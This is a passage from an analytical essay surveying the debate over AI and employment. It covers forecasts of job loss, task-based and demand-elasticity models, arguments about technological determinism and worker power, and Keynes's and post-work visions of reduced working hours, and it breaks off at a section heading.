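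By June, Amodei had grown more worried. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of large and enduring job loss, and thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI copies human thinking so broadly. He added in a footnote that the pace of change might overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. Speed alone supports only the prediction of a painful transition, and his case for lasting losses also needs the claim that AI will take most of the new work. The same month, Anthropic (2026) warned that if AI became a general substitute for labour, retraining and job-search help might not restore full employment.

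Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

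He explained this partly by AI's uneven abilities. Claude did not handle all the tasks in any one occupation on the US Labor Department's list, and complex work still needed people to direct it and catch mistakes. But an employer can cut staff without automating a whole job, so this offers limited comfort, as does Brynjolfsson's study of 950 occupations. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), McCrory also allowed that future models might replace more labour and that weak hiring of young people in exposed jobs needed watching.

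McCrory's analysis is evidence against the idea that AI is already a general substitute for workers. Lichtenberg presents it as showing that Amodei was wrong, but McCrory was describing the past and the next twelve months, and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

In September McCrory joined Korinek, Jones and others in a study of what might happen by then, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). They modelled three scenarios for the United States, without saying how likely each one is. In the modest scenario AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. This group includes managers, professionals, and sales and office staff.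 Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts unemployment across the whole workforce in this scenario at nearly 12 per cent, close to the bottom of Amodei's range.

In the extreme scenario, the wages of cognitive workers end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, but those of everyone else, such as builders and electricians, end up 34 per cent higher. When AI makes office work cheap, the work it cannot do becomes more valuable. Korinek and Juelfs feared a general fall in wages in 2022, and an important reason for the difference is that the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. People who lose office jobs can still move into physical work, although many take a long time to do so.

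The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so the calm McCrory found in July 2026 is consistent with any of them.

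## The case that work changes but does not run out

Economists who reject the forecast of a lasting shortage of work usually accept that machines will take over many more tasks and that some occupations will disappear, but they deny that the amount of work is fixed. Autor, Chin and colleagues object in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most research on automation has treated the tasks people do as a finite list, so that every new machine leaves workers with fewer tasks. They think history contradicts this, because other kinds of work grew as farming, textiles and mining lost jobs.

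### The task model

Much of this argument now uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They are not optimists about automation, which can raise or lower wages in their model.

In the model, an economy produces output by completing a range of tasks. Machines do the tasks at which people have the least advantage over them, and people do the rest. Suppose there are 100 tasks, the economy spends the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60 per cent of all income, a labour share of 0.60.

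Acemoglu and Restrepo call it the displacement effect when machines take over tasks that people did. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over six, people are left with 54. But new tasks also appear that people do better than machines, such as repairing the new equipment or selling products that did not exist before, which is the reinstatement effect. If three new tasks for people replace three old ones that machines did, people have 57 of the 100 and the labour share is 0.57. There is also a productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises output and spending, so employers need more of the work that people still do. In these terms, Susskind predicts that displacement will eventually exceed the other two effects combined.

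In its simplest form, the model reduces to a formula for the average wage:

wage = labour share × output per worker

The formula is true by definition, since the average wage is total pay divided by the number of workers. Displacement and reinstatement change the labour share, and the productivity effect changes output per worker. The table shows what happens if each worker at first produces $100,000 a year and automation then cuts the labour share from 0.60 to 0.57.

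| | Before | Output per worker rises 3% | Output per worker rises 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $103,000 | $108,000 |
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $58,710 | $61,560 |
| Change in wage | | about –2% | about +2.6% |

Workers break even if output per worker rises by about 5.3 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but barely raises productivity. Tawil describes a shop that replaced its cashiers with kiosks. Suppose a cashier there costs $20 an hour. A kiosk that costs $19 an hour saves the shop only $1, which leaves customers and owners with almost nothing extra to spend elsewhere, while a kiosk that costs $2 saves $18. The cashier loses the job either way, so a mediocre machine can be worse for workers as a group than an excellent one that does the same tasks. But an excellent machine may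 also be able to do more tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) give a reason to expect disappointing gains from automation. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because of a strong union, and employers have the most to gain from automating these workers' tasks. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $30 an hour but in another job would earn only $20 and produce $20 worth of goods. A machine that costs $25 an hour saves the employer $5. The worker moves to the other job and loses $10. The economy now spends $25 an hour on a machine to free labour worth $20, so it is $5 an hour worse off.

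Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more hopeful. They estimate that when the US labour share falls by 1 per cent, output per worker rises by about 3.4 per cent, which leaves wages 2.4 per cent higher. They argue that this happens because rich countries have a lot of capital per worker, so giving machines more tasks adds a lot to output. They credit the falling labour share with about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

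These estimates deserve little confidence because they depend on the units used to measure capital. The calculation uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the size of the effect and could reverse it. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If the labour share fell because powerful companies raised prices or held down pay, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson likewise think workers need bargaining power to share in the gains. But Autor and Kausik are right that a falling labour share does not by itself show that wages are falling.

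The formula is also useful for checking reassuring forecasts. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5 per cent over a decade, slowly enough to avoid a sustained rise in unemployment. Yet if AI also cut the labour share from 0.60 to 0.58, workers would gain nothing from that increase. *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), also from Oxford Economics, argues that mass job destruction would require both huge productivity gains and AI that mainly replaces workers. The point about productivity is sound, because if 20 per cent fewer workers produce the same output, each of them produces 25 per cent more. Slow productivity growth is therefore evidence against mass unemployment, but pay could still fall.

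### Demand

In a single industry, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand. For small changes, it is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent cut in price.

Suppose 1,000 people make cloth, and a new machine halves both the labour needed for each yard and the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.5, a rise of 41 per cent. Each yard needs half as much labour, so the industry needs 707 workers, about 29 per cent fewer. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise by 183 per cent and the industry needs 1,414 workers, about 41 per cent more. If the elasticity is one, sales double and employment stays the same.

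American cotton mills show how automation can create jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more workers. In steel, by contrast, employment fell from more than 500,000 American production workers in 1958 to 100,000 in 2011. Imports explain part of that fall, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He puts the elasticity of demand at roughly 2.1 for cotton cloth in 1810, but only about 0.16 for steel by 1982.

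Steel went through a period like that of the early cotton mills, with a price elasticity of demand of about 3.5 in 1860. Bessen attributes the later fall in elasticity to the different uses people have for a product. When cloth is expensive, people buy it for essential clothing. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, and then curtains. Eventually they have nearly all the cloth they want, and further price cuts add very little to sales. Employment in an industry therefore tends to rise for decades as productivity improves and then to fall, even if the machines keep improving at the same rate.

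This weakens the argument that AI will destroy jobs because it is improving so fast. If demand is elastic, faster improvement creates jobs faster. When Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, he in effect assumed an elasticity of at least one.

Radiology is a promising example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that it has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. Mayo's experience shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI in a job without needing fewer people to do it. It does not prove that AI raised demand for radiologists, because Mayo might have needed more of them anyway.

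Elastic demand helps workers only if competition forces companies to pass on their savings as lower prices, because customers will not buy more if the price stays the same. People must also still be needed for part of the work. If machines do all of it, Bessen notes, extra demand creates no jobs.

He thought complete automation was rare. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others declined for different reasons; boarding-house keepers, for example, lost their customers. But he limited his analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years, because after that, markets might be saturated and AI might be able to replace whole occupations.

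### New kinds of work

If demand for existing products eventually dries up, the long-run case depends on new tasks. Autor and colleagues looked for them by compiling eight decades of new job titles and linking them to US census records. They found that about 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had not existed in 1940. They use "occupation" narrowly, to mean something closer to a specialty. A wind turbine technician counts as a new occupation, but much of the work would be familiar to an electrician from 1940.

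The finding is good evidence against the idea of a finite list of tasks. It is weaker evidence about how well workers will cope with AI, because it describes the mix of jobs and not their number. The share of workers in new specialties could still be 60 per cent if total employment had halved. Autor's earlier observation that the share of Americans in work rose over the twentieth century is better evidence about the number of jobs.

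The new specialties also arrived slowly, at an average of less than one percentage point of employment a year (60 per cent over 78 years). The extreme scenario that Korinek, McCrory and their colleagues modelled would require new occupations to appear faster than they have ever had to.

Autor and colleagues also used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that make its output more valuable. The second kind raises demand for workers and leads to new specialties, while the first lowers demand and slows the appearance of new specialties. The same occupations tend to get both, so we cannot tell from an occupation's heavy exposure to new technology whether it will grow or shrink.

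*New Frontiers* finds that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than it did before, while the benefit from the other inventions has not grown. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when they attributed weak growth in demand for American labour to faster displacement of workers, slower creation of new tasks for them and slower productivity growth. Since 1980, new work has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Those professions are now among the jobs most exposed to generative AI, so they may be a less reliable source of new work than they were.

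### AI as normal technology

Slow adoption would give new tasks more time to appear. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They still expect its effects to be profound, and place their expectations about labour towards the more aggressive end of the range of economists' views.

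They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan illustrates them with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay. Researchers first develop a method, such as a large language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. In the final stage, people and institutions change how they work, and software might become highly personalised. Each stage has its own delays, and the last can require new laws or the cooperation of many organisations.

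Narayanan and Kapoor say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They do not expect technical limits to stop AI's progress, but they think many of the obstacles to its effects lie outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, and a better computer program would not remove the obstacles to replacing that technology.

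They also distinguish between making AI available and getting people to use it. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months, but almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which chose the model automatically. The example therefore only partly supports their case, because a product change removed an obstacle that might have looked like a slow-changing habit.

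Even widespread adoption of AI may not reduce work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in competitive fields such as law, higher productivity can lead to an arms race. If lawyers on both sides use AI to produce more arguments, each side has more to read and answer. This keeps the lawyers employed, though their clients may be no better off.

The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's impact can be gradual at first even if AI is not much like earlier technologies. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with electricity, which could not learn the new jobs it helped to create. But the blogger thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about employment over the next decade.

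### How the case stands in late 2026

In 2019 Bessen expected most automation to remain partial because AI "fails miserably" at many things people do. That reason is much weaker now that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The case against a lasting shortage of work now depends more on adoption, demand and new tasks than on what AI cannot do.

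Software engineering is a good test of whether work runs out, because AI is very capable there, companies have adopted it quickly and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that the evidence is already enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some threshold of ability. They describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI reduces the work of execution, but people still decide what to build and make sure it works for the customer. They think better AI will not be enough to automate those two parts.

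Suppose a project takes 10 days of deciding, 20 days of writing code and 10 days of delivery, and AI cuts the coding to 2 days. The project now takes 22 days instead of 40, so the employer needs 45 per cent fewer engineers to produce the same amount of software. To keep them all busy, customers would have to want about 82 per cent more software. Even if coding took no time, deciding and delivery would still take 20 days, so half the engineers would keep their jobs with no increase in demand. The other half would keep theirs only if lower prices led customers to buy enough extra software.

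Demand for software may well be that elastic. Most organisations can think of programs they would like but cannot afford, and O’Reilly’s *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) described demand for software engineers as recovering in the spring. But this makes software a doubtful guide to other occupations. A company does not need many more sets of books when bookkeeping gets cheaper, so bookkeepers could lose more jobs than engineers even if their employers adopt AI later and use it for a smaller share of the work.

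Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also become less worried. Fathom's *Old Playbooks, New Disruption* reports that in 2026 he told a banking conference in Sydney that the entry-level office job losses he had expected had not happened, and that he no longer foresaw a "jobs apocalypse". The absence of those losses is some evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it is also consistent with adoption having only just begun. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that AI was still absorbing resources faster than it was generating returns. If so, most of its effect on productivity is still to come, and much of its displacement of workers may be too.

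Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this, but AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. They reply that even a self-improving system would face the same external obstacles. That is a reason to expect a slow transition, but it does not show that people would keep the new tasks once employers had adopted a system that could learn those tasks as quickly as they appeared.

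## The objection that technology is chosen, not fated

Most forecasts about jobs begin with what AI will be able to do and derive the consequences from that. Many sociologists and some economists think this is the wrong place to begin, because people decide which machines to build, what to use them for and who gets the savings. A forecast that ignores those decisions treats automation as something outside human control.

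### Strong and weak determinism

The critics call the view they oppose technological determinism. Its strong form holds that technology causes social outcomes, so anyone who knew what the machines could do would know what would happen to workers. Its weak form holds that technology follows its own course and governments can only react, for example with retraining or a basic income. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Good Jobs*, finds the weak form in both hopeful and fearful writing. He says both assume that the path of technology is more or less settled and that "the only genuinely open question is the public policy response".

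Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the boldest recent statement of the strong form. They argue that "little can stop the inexorable march towards the full automation of the economy", and that we should be glad. They have a commercial interest in saying so. Their essay ends with a job advertisement, and their company, Mechanize, aims for the "full automation of all work", according to Dyos (2025) in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

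Writers who fear automation use similar language. The American futurist Martin Ford, in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), attributes progress to "the relentless acceleration in computer technology". The worst outcome he imagines is an "automated feudalism" in which most people are superfluous. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a video called "AI could wipe out the working class". *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, from Technology and Society, discusses the video as an example of determinist thinking.

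The weak form is more common among politicians and economists. In his farewell address, Barack Obama warned of "the relentless pace of automation", then called for better education, stronger unions and a better safety net. He treated only the response to automation as a choice, not its pace. In *Automation*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman (2017) attributes much the same view to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, writing that for them the effects of technology are political "but the causes are not". This fairly describes their main programme, but not the "wild" ideas for steering inventors at the end of their book.

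Individual writers often shift from one form to the other. Ford warns against putting technology "front and center" in the explanation, but Wajcman notices that he soon does it again. Yet he also recommends a guaranteed income, which would make little sense if machines alone determined how people live.

### Who decides what to automate

Howcroft and Taylor (2022), in *Automation and the future of work*, ask what is shaping automation and its predicted effects, instead of the usual question of how many jobs will go. They use an approach called the social shaping of technology, which Wajcman helped to found in the 1980s. Engineering limits what a machine can do, but whether an employer buys it also depends on what the workers cost, what the employer is trying to achieve, and how much power the workers have to object.

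Fast food shows how labour costs enter the argument. When American workers campaigned for a minimum wage of $15 an hour, billboards in San Francisco carried the threat that touchscreens would replace them. The economic historian Aaron Benanav, writing in New Left Review in 2019, replied that many European fast-food workers already worked alongside touchscreens and often earned more than Americans did. So touchscreens alone don't determine workers' pay. The threat still had some force, because high wages may be one reason European restaurants bought the screens, as the social-shaping approach would lead us to expect.

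Employers may also automate to gain power over workers. The think tank Autonomy says that automated cargo docks are less productive than ordinary ones, and that companies introduce them anyway, which weakens the dockers' unions. Power may be the motive here, but a dock can move fewer containers an hour and still be cheaper to run, and a union may lose strength even if nobody planned it.

Cohen's own research in consumer electronics factories gives better evidence that employers' aims shape jobs. Engineers there designed each task to take 25 to 30 seconds, with a fixture to hold the device and a conveyor belt to set the pace. They wanted very high volume without mistakes, and jobs that needed no judgment suited that aim. One man who had stayed more than a year saw no reason to be proud of it, since he had learned the job in 15 minutes. At one plant, workers stayed about 70 days on average.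 Cohen thinks engineers could aim to create good jobs as well as good phones, though it is harder to say whether they could do so at the same cost.

Wajcman applies this kind of reasoning to robots that look after old people, whose makers point to a shortage of carers. She suggests that the shortage might disappear if carers were paid as well as programmers, and that their low pay has a lot to do with most of them being women. Kelan (2022), in *Automation Anxiety and Augmentation Aspiration*, found a related blind spot in six popular books on the future of work. The fears they expressed centred on jobs that men usually hold. They recommended social and emotional skills as safe from machines, but left unclear who would get credit for having them.

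Wajcman's main complaint is that utopian and dystopian prophecies both avoid the question of how far the pursuit of profit shapes the machines. Daniel Susskind and his father Richard, in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), hope that intelligent systems will give everyone free access to expert advice, while Ford fears mass unemployment. Wajcman says of the Susskinds that "the only actors are the machines themselves". But someone will own the system that gives the free advice, and may later decide to charge for it. Spencer adds, in *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*, that the hopeful and the fearful both expect less work and differ only on whether that is good.

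The social-shaping approach is better at explaining why one workplace automates and another doesn't than at predicting the total number of jobs. In 2017 Wajcman saw little convincing evidence that technology was causing large-scale unemployment or soon would, and she was right about the years that followed. She also doubted that online systems could convey all of a professional's practical expertise, but AI has since come much closer to doing so. Her argument about ownership still holds, because ownership matters more when machines are more capable.

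### Morgan's quasi-determinism

The economist Jamie Morgan (2019) wrote in *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?* that the public was absorbing something close to technological determinism, though no one had set out to defend it. He called this quasi-determinism and blamed it largely on numbers.

Morgan's main example is the Oxford estimate, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It rested on expert opinion about what machines would be able to do, and left out laws, institutions and whether employers would choose to buy the machines. Newspapers reported the figure and governments cited it. Other researchers responded with their own figures, and the argument became about whether 47 per cent or 9 per cent was nearer the truth. Morgan thinks people then came to see the range of estimates as the range of possible futures.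 The message they take from it, in Morgan's words, is "the future is coming, so you better get used to it". They become anxious but also passive, because they think they can only adapt.

Morgan uses the *Made Smarter Review*, which the British government published in 2017, to show how such estimates enter policy. Sixteen senior executives, two university vice-chancellors, an entrepreneur in residence and the head of the employers' federation led the review. In their best case, new technology would eliminate 295,000 jobs and create 470,000. They presented adoption as a global race against Germany, China and the United States. Morgan points out that such a belief can be self-fulfilling. If every firm thinks its rivals are about to automate, each has a reason to go first, and the race begins whether or not the technology is ready.

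He explains persuasively how the numbers circulate, but his account of their effect on the public is much less convincing. The surveys he cites show that people in Britain and the United States feel worried and unprepared. They don't show that forecasts caused the worry, or that worried people do less. Wajcman, following the sociologist John Urry, also thinks dystopian writing breeds fatalism, and has the same problem with evidence. Alarm can also move people to act. Sanders has campaigned for a shorter working week and a tax on robots, and the Americans who raised the alarm about automation in the early 1960s wanted a guaranteed income.

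Morgan's remark that no one defends determinism is out of date, since Barnett and colleagues now defend it openly. In one way this helps both Morgan and his critics, because an explicit claim is easier to test than a background assumption.

### Power and Progress

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give the most developed account of how society might choose differently. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they dispute the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the belief that better machines eventually raise everyone's wages. They think this happens only if the machines make additional workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain.

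Their history includes many cases where one of these was missing. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, cleaned cotton far faster than people could by hand. It made the American South rich, and planters responded by extending slavery and driving enslaved people harder. In Britain, ordinary workers gained little from the early factories. Their position improved later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more of them and they won the right to organise and to vote.

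Acemoglu and Johnson think the owners of digital technology have steered it towards replacing workers and monitoring them. Monitoring can be profitable even if it produces nothing. An employer who cannot see how hard people work may pay them $22 an hour for a job that would otherwise pay $18, so that workers have something to lose if they are caught slacking. If a camera can monitor a worker for $1 an hour, the employer can cut the wage to $18 and save $3 an hour. The worker loses $4 an hour and output stays the same, so together they are $1 an hour worse off.

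Since people steered technology in this direction, Acemoglu and Johnson believe they can steer it in another. They want stronger unions and civic groups, public money for tools that make workers more useful, and the break-up of the largest technology companies. They would also change taxes. They estimate that the United States taxes labour at over 25 per cent and equipment and software at under 5 per cent. If a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000, the worker is cheaper. With tax at 25 and 5 per cent, the worker costs $62,500 and the machine $57,750, so tax alone leads the employer to buy the machine.

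The tax proposal is the most convincing part of the programme because, unlike public funding for worker-friendly tools, it doesn't require officials to guess which inventions will help workers. That is hard to guess because, as Brynjolfsson's examples showed, the same program can help one lawyer and replace another. The programme is also politically difficult, because if technology companies are powerful enough to choose the direction of technology, they can probably influence the government that is supposed to redirect it. Acemoglu and Johnson know this, so they put so much weight on unions and public opinion, but in their own account of Britain, that kind of power took most of a century to build.

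### Slow growth as the culprit

Benanav disagrees with nearly everyone above about what has gone wrong. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the kind of automation that owners have chosen, but Benanav thinks weak demand for labour comes mainly from slow economic growth.

Benanav describes an "automation discourse" that runs from Silicon Valley to the radical left. Its adherents hold that machines are already displacing workers and raising unemployment, and that a largely automated society is near. They think this ought to free people but will ruin them as long as they must work to live, and that only a basic income can prevent the disaster. Benanav agrees that there are too few good jobs, but he rejects automation as the explanation.

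Benanav's argument starts from the fact that employment in an industry grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of output per worker. If output grows by 6 per cent a year and productivity by 5 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 3 per cent, employment shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, even though productivity growth has slowed. Benanav thinks this happened to manufacturing in rich countries after the early 1970s. As more countries made the same goods for the same markets, profits fell, companies invested less, and no other sector replaced manufacturing as the main source of growth. People who lost factory jobs could not afford to stay unemployed, so they took insecure, badly paid service work. He therefore expects underemployment more than mass unemployment.

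The weak productivity figures of the 2010s favour Benanav over Brynjolfsson and McAfee, since rapid automation should have raised productivity. The accounts show that output slowed more than productivity did, but they don't show why, so his explanation, global overcapacity, needs separate evidence. In 2019 he also cited the clumsiness of machines and the inability of digital assistants to do a job without human help, which are much weaker reasons to doubt rapid automation now. If Brynjolfsson is right that productivity growth has picked up, the next few years will be a better test of Benanav's case, which will be stronger if good jobs are plentiful while productivity grows quickly and weaker if they aren't.

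The two diagnoses imply different remedies. If Benanav is right, steering inventors towards better machines would do little for workers as long as investment and growth stayed weak.

### Does competition leave any choice?

Critics of determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic before working on AI governance at Google DeepMind, agreed in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that it opens the door, but said that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and the others must copy it or lose ground. He mentions farming, which spread even though it seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. It is hard to believe that most people would have chosen that result.

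Firms can be caught in the same way. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in an invented industry with two identical firms.

| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its staff | $10 million | $3 million |
| Firm automates | $14 million | $7 million |

The firm earns $4 million more by automating, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both automate and each earns $7 million instead of $10 million. Customers may gain from lower prices, but neither firm could have protected its workers' jobs by acting alone.

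States face similar pressure. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two hundred years of data, finds that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. But this pressure varies with how power is distributed among states, so even this evidence does not show that competition makes adoption inevitable.

Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that humanity has little control even over which technologies appear. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Such coincidences suggest that inventions appear once their prerequisites exist, whoever is working on them. But they are not evidence about the wages in an aluminium smelter or the hours a telephone operator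 works.

Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States. Barnett and colleagues reply that this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job, and that nobody has managed to give up a technology with large, quick and unique advantages. They acknowledge that human cloning looks like an exception, but say its benefits would take decades to arrive. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago draws a more hopeful lesson from energy. He wants inventors to build the AI equivalent of renewable power, a technology good enough to compete with the one it is meant to displace. Barnett and colleagues doubt that any such technology could last, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

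They may be right about the long run. But they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and this matters a great deal to people at work today, for whom a delay of twenty years is half a career. Dafoe's distinction between scales is useful here. Over centuries, competition may select the technologies that give the most power, but over a few years a law or a contract can still determine how a particular workplace uses them.

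Hollywood's screenwriters won such a contract in 2023, after a 148-day strike that was partly about generative AI. Under the agreement, writers could use AI if the studio consented, but studios could not require it. Studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. They also could not count AI text as source material. Doing so might have let them pay a writer the lower rate for adapting a script instead of the full rate for writing one. The contract changed who decided when to use AI and who got paid, although the studios had access to the same models as before.

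The Writers Guild could do this because it bargained with all the major studios at once. No studio that signed had to fear that another would undercut it by replacing its writers, so both firms in the table could stay in the top left-hand corner. The agreement did not bind people who make videos outside the studio system, and it could not stop the studios from commissioning fewer shows. It would also be hard to copy, since only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

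## The case for welcoming less work

Hollywood's screenwriters bargained to keep their work, but another tradition holds that people should be glad when machines reduce the work they have to do, provided everyone shares the savings. Its best-known statement is Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour work week within a century.

### What Keynes got right and wrong

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have could be fully met, though the desire to feel superior to others might have no limit. Once those needs were met, he expected people to prefer free time to more goods. Because he thought most would still want a little work to be content,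 he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

Keynes was right about incomes. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, Friedman (2015) found US output per person on course for the full eightfold rise. Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries, but Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts its output per person in 2011 at just over five times the 1931 level.

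Keynes was wrong to predict a fifteen-hour week. The American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then levelled off, at 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week would amount to 780 hours a year.

Friedman's main explanation is inequality. After inflation, the median American family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012, so the typical family had little extra income to trade for free time. This fits the date at which hours stopped falling. Another explanation is that people work longer because jobs have become more pleasant, but the timing doesn't fit, since the move from farms and factories to offices began long before the 1970s.

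Slow income growth does not seem to be the full explanation. If it were, people whose pay rose fastest should have cut their hours most, but British time diaries in Crafts's paper show a different pattern. Between 1974 and 2014, paid work by highly educated men rose from 320 to 332 minutes a day, while that of the least educated fell from 356 to 318. A pay rise makes free time easier to afford, but it also means giving up more pay for each hour off, and for well-paid men the second effect may have been stronger.

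*Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*, Spencer's 2018 paper, attributes long working hours to advertising, which kept creating new wants, and to the weakness of workers. After the war, unions put higher pay ahead of shorter hours, and since the 1970s they have often been too weak to win either. Skidelsky cites surveys in which people in most developed countries say they would like to work less.

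Crafts adds that much of the free time came in old age. A British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have raised those hours by 53 per cent, given the lifespans that experts expected in the 1930s. Some of the hours outside paid work went on housework, however, and leisure alone rose by roughly 42 per cent. The figures leave out women, many more of whom took paid jobs.

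A long retirement is a reason to keep working long hours before it. Suppose a man earns £30,000 a year and will receive a pension of two-thirds of his final salary. If he goes half-time at 55 and retires at 65, he loses £150,000 in pay, and his pension falls from £20,000 a year to £10,000. The smaller pension would cost him another £114,000 at 1931 life expectancy, or £183,000 at 2011 life expectancy. Few private employers still offer this kind of pension, but anyone saving for a longer old age is under similar pressure.

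### The post-work demands

Keynes expected the working week to shrink as capitalism made people richer, but post-work writers think people will have to fight for shorter hours. In *Inventing the Future*, the political theorists Srnicek and Williams (2015) demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic.

Post-work advocates use "work" to mean paid employment, in which people sell their time because they need the money. They object to the compulsion as well as the tedium. In *Post-Work*, a survey of the movement, Beckett (2018) points out that even severely disabled people in Britain have had to look for jobs to claim benefits. People who depend on a wage cannot easily refuse a bad job, and a basic income high enough to live on would let them do so.

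Srnicek and Williams intend their demands to support one another. A basic income protects the people whom automation displaces, and a shorter working week shares the remaining work among more people. They also attack the work ethic, because voters who believe that income must be earned through work will not support paying people who do none. They treat full automation as a goal rather than a forecast, and accept that society may never reach it.

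The British journalist Paul Mason bases a similar programme on a theory about information technology. In ZNetwork's *The end of capitalism has begun*, he argues that this technology has reduced the need for work and loosened the link between work and wages. His example, which Afflictor quotes, is a business flight where passengers switch between spreadsheets, films and solitaire and nobody times them. He thinks that if employers no longer pay by the hour, society could separate income from work more generally.

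Mason also thinks cheap labour is holding automation back. In Liberal Culture's interview *Capitalism is finished*, he describes a warehouse that machines could run entirely, but where people cost less because wages and union rights are so poor. He wants governments to set an example by automating their own services first. His complaint, unusually, is that there is too little automation. The post-work programme therefore does not depend on the forecasts of mass job loss being right, because these writers see slow automation as a reason to speed it up.

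### Is most work pointless?

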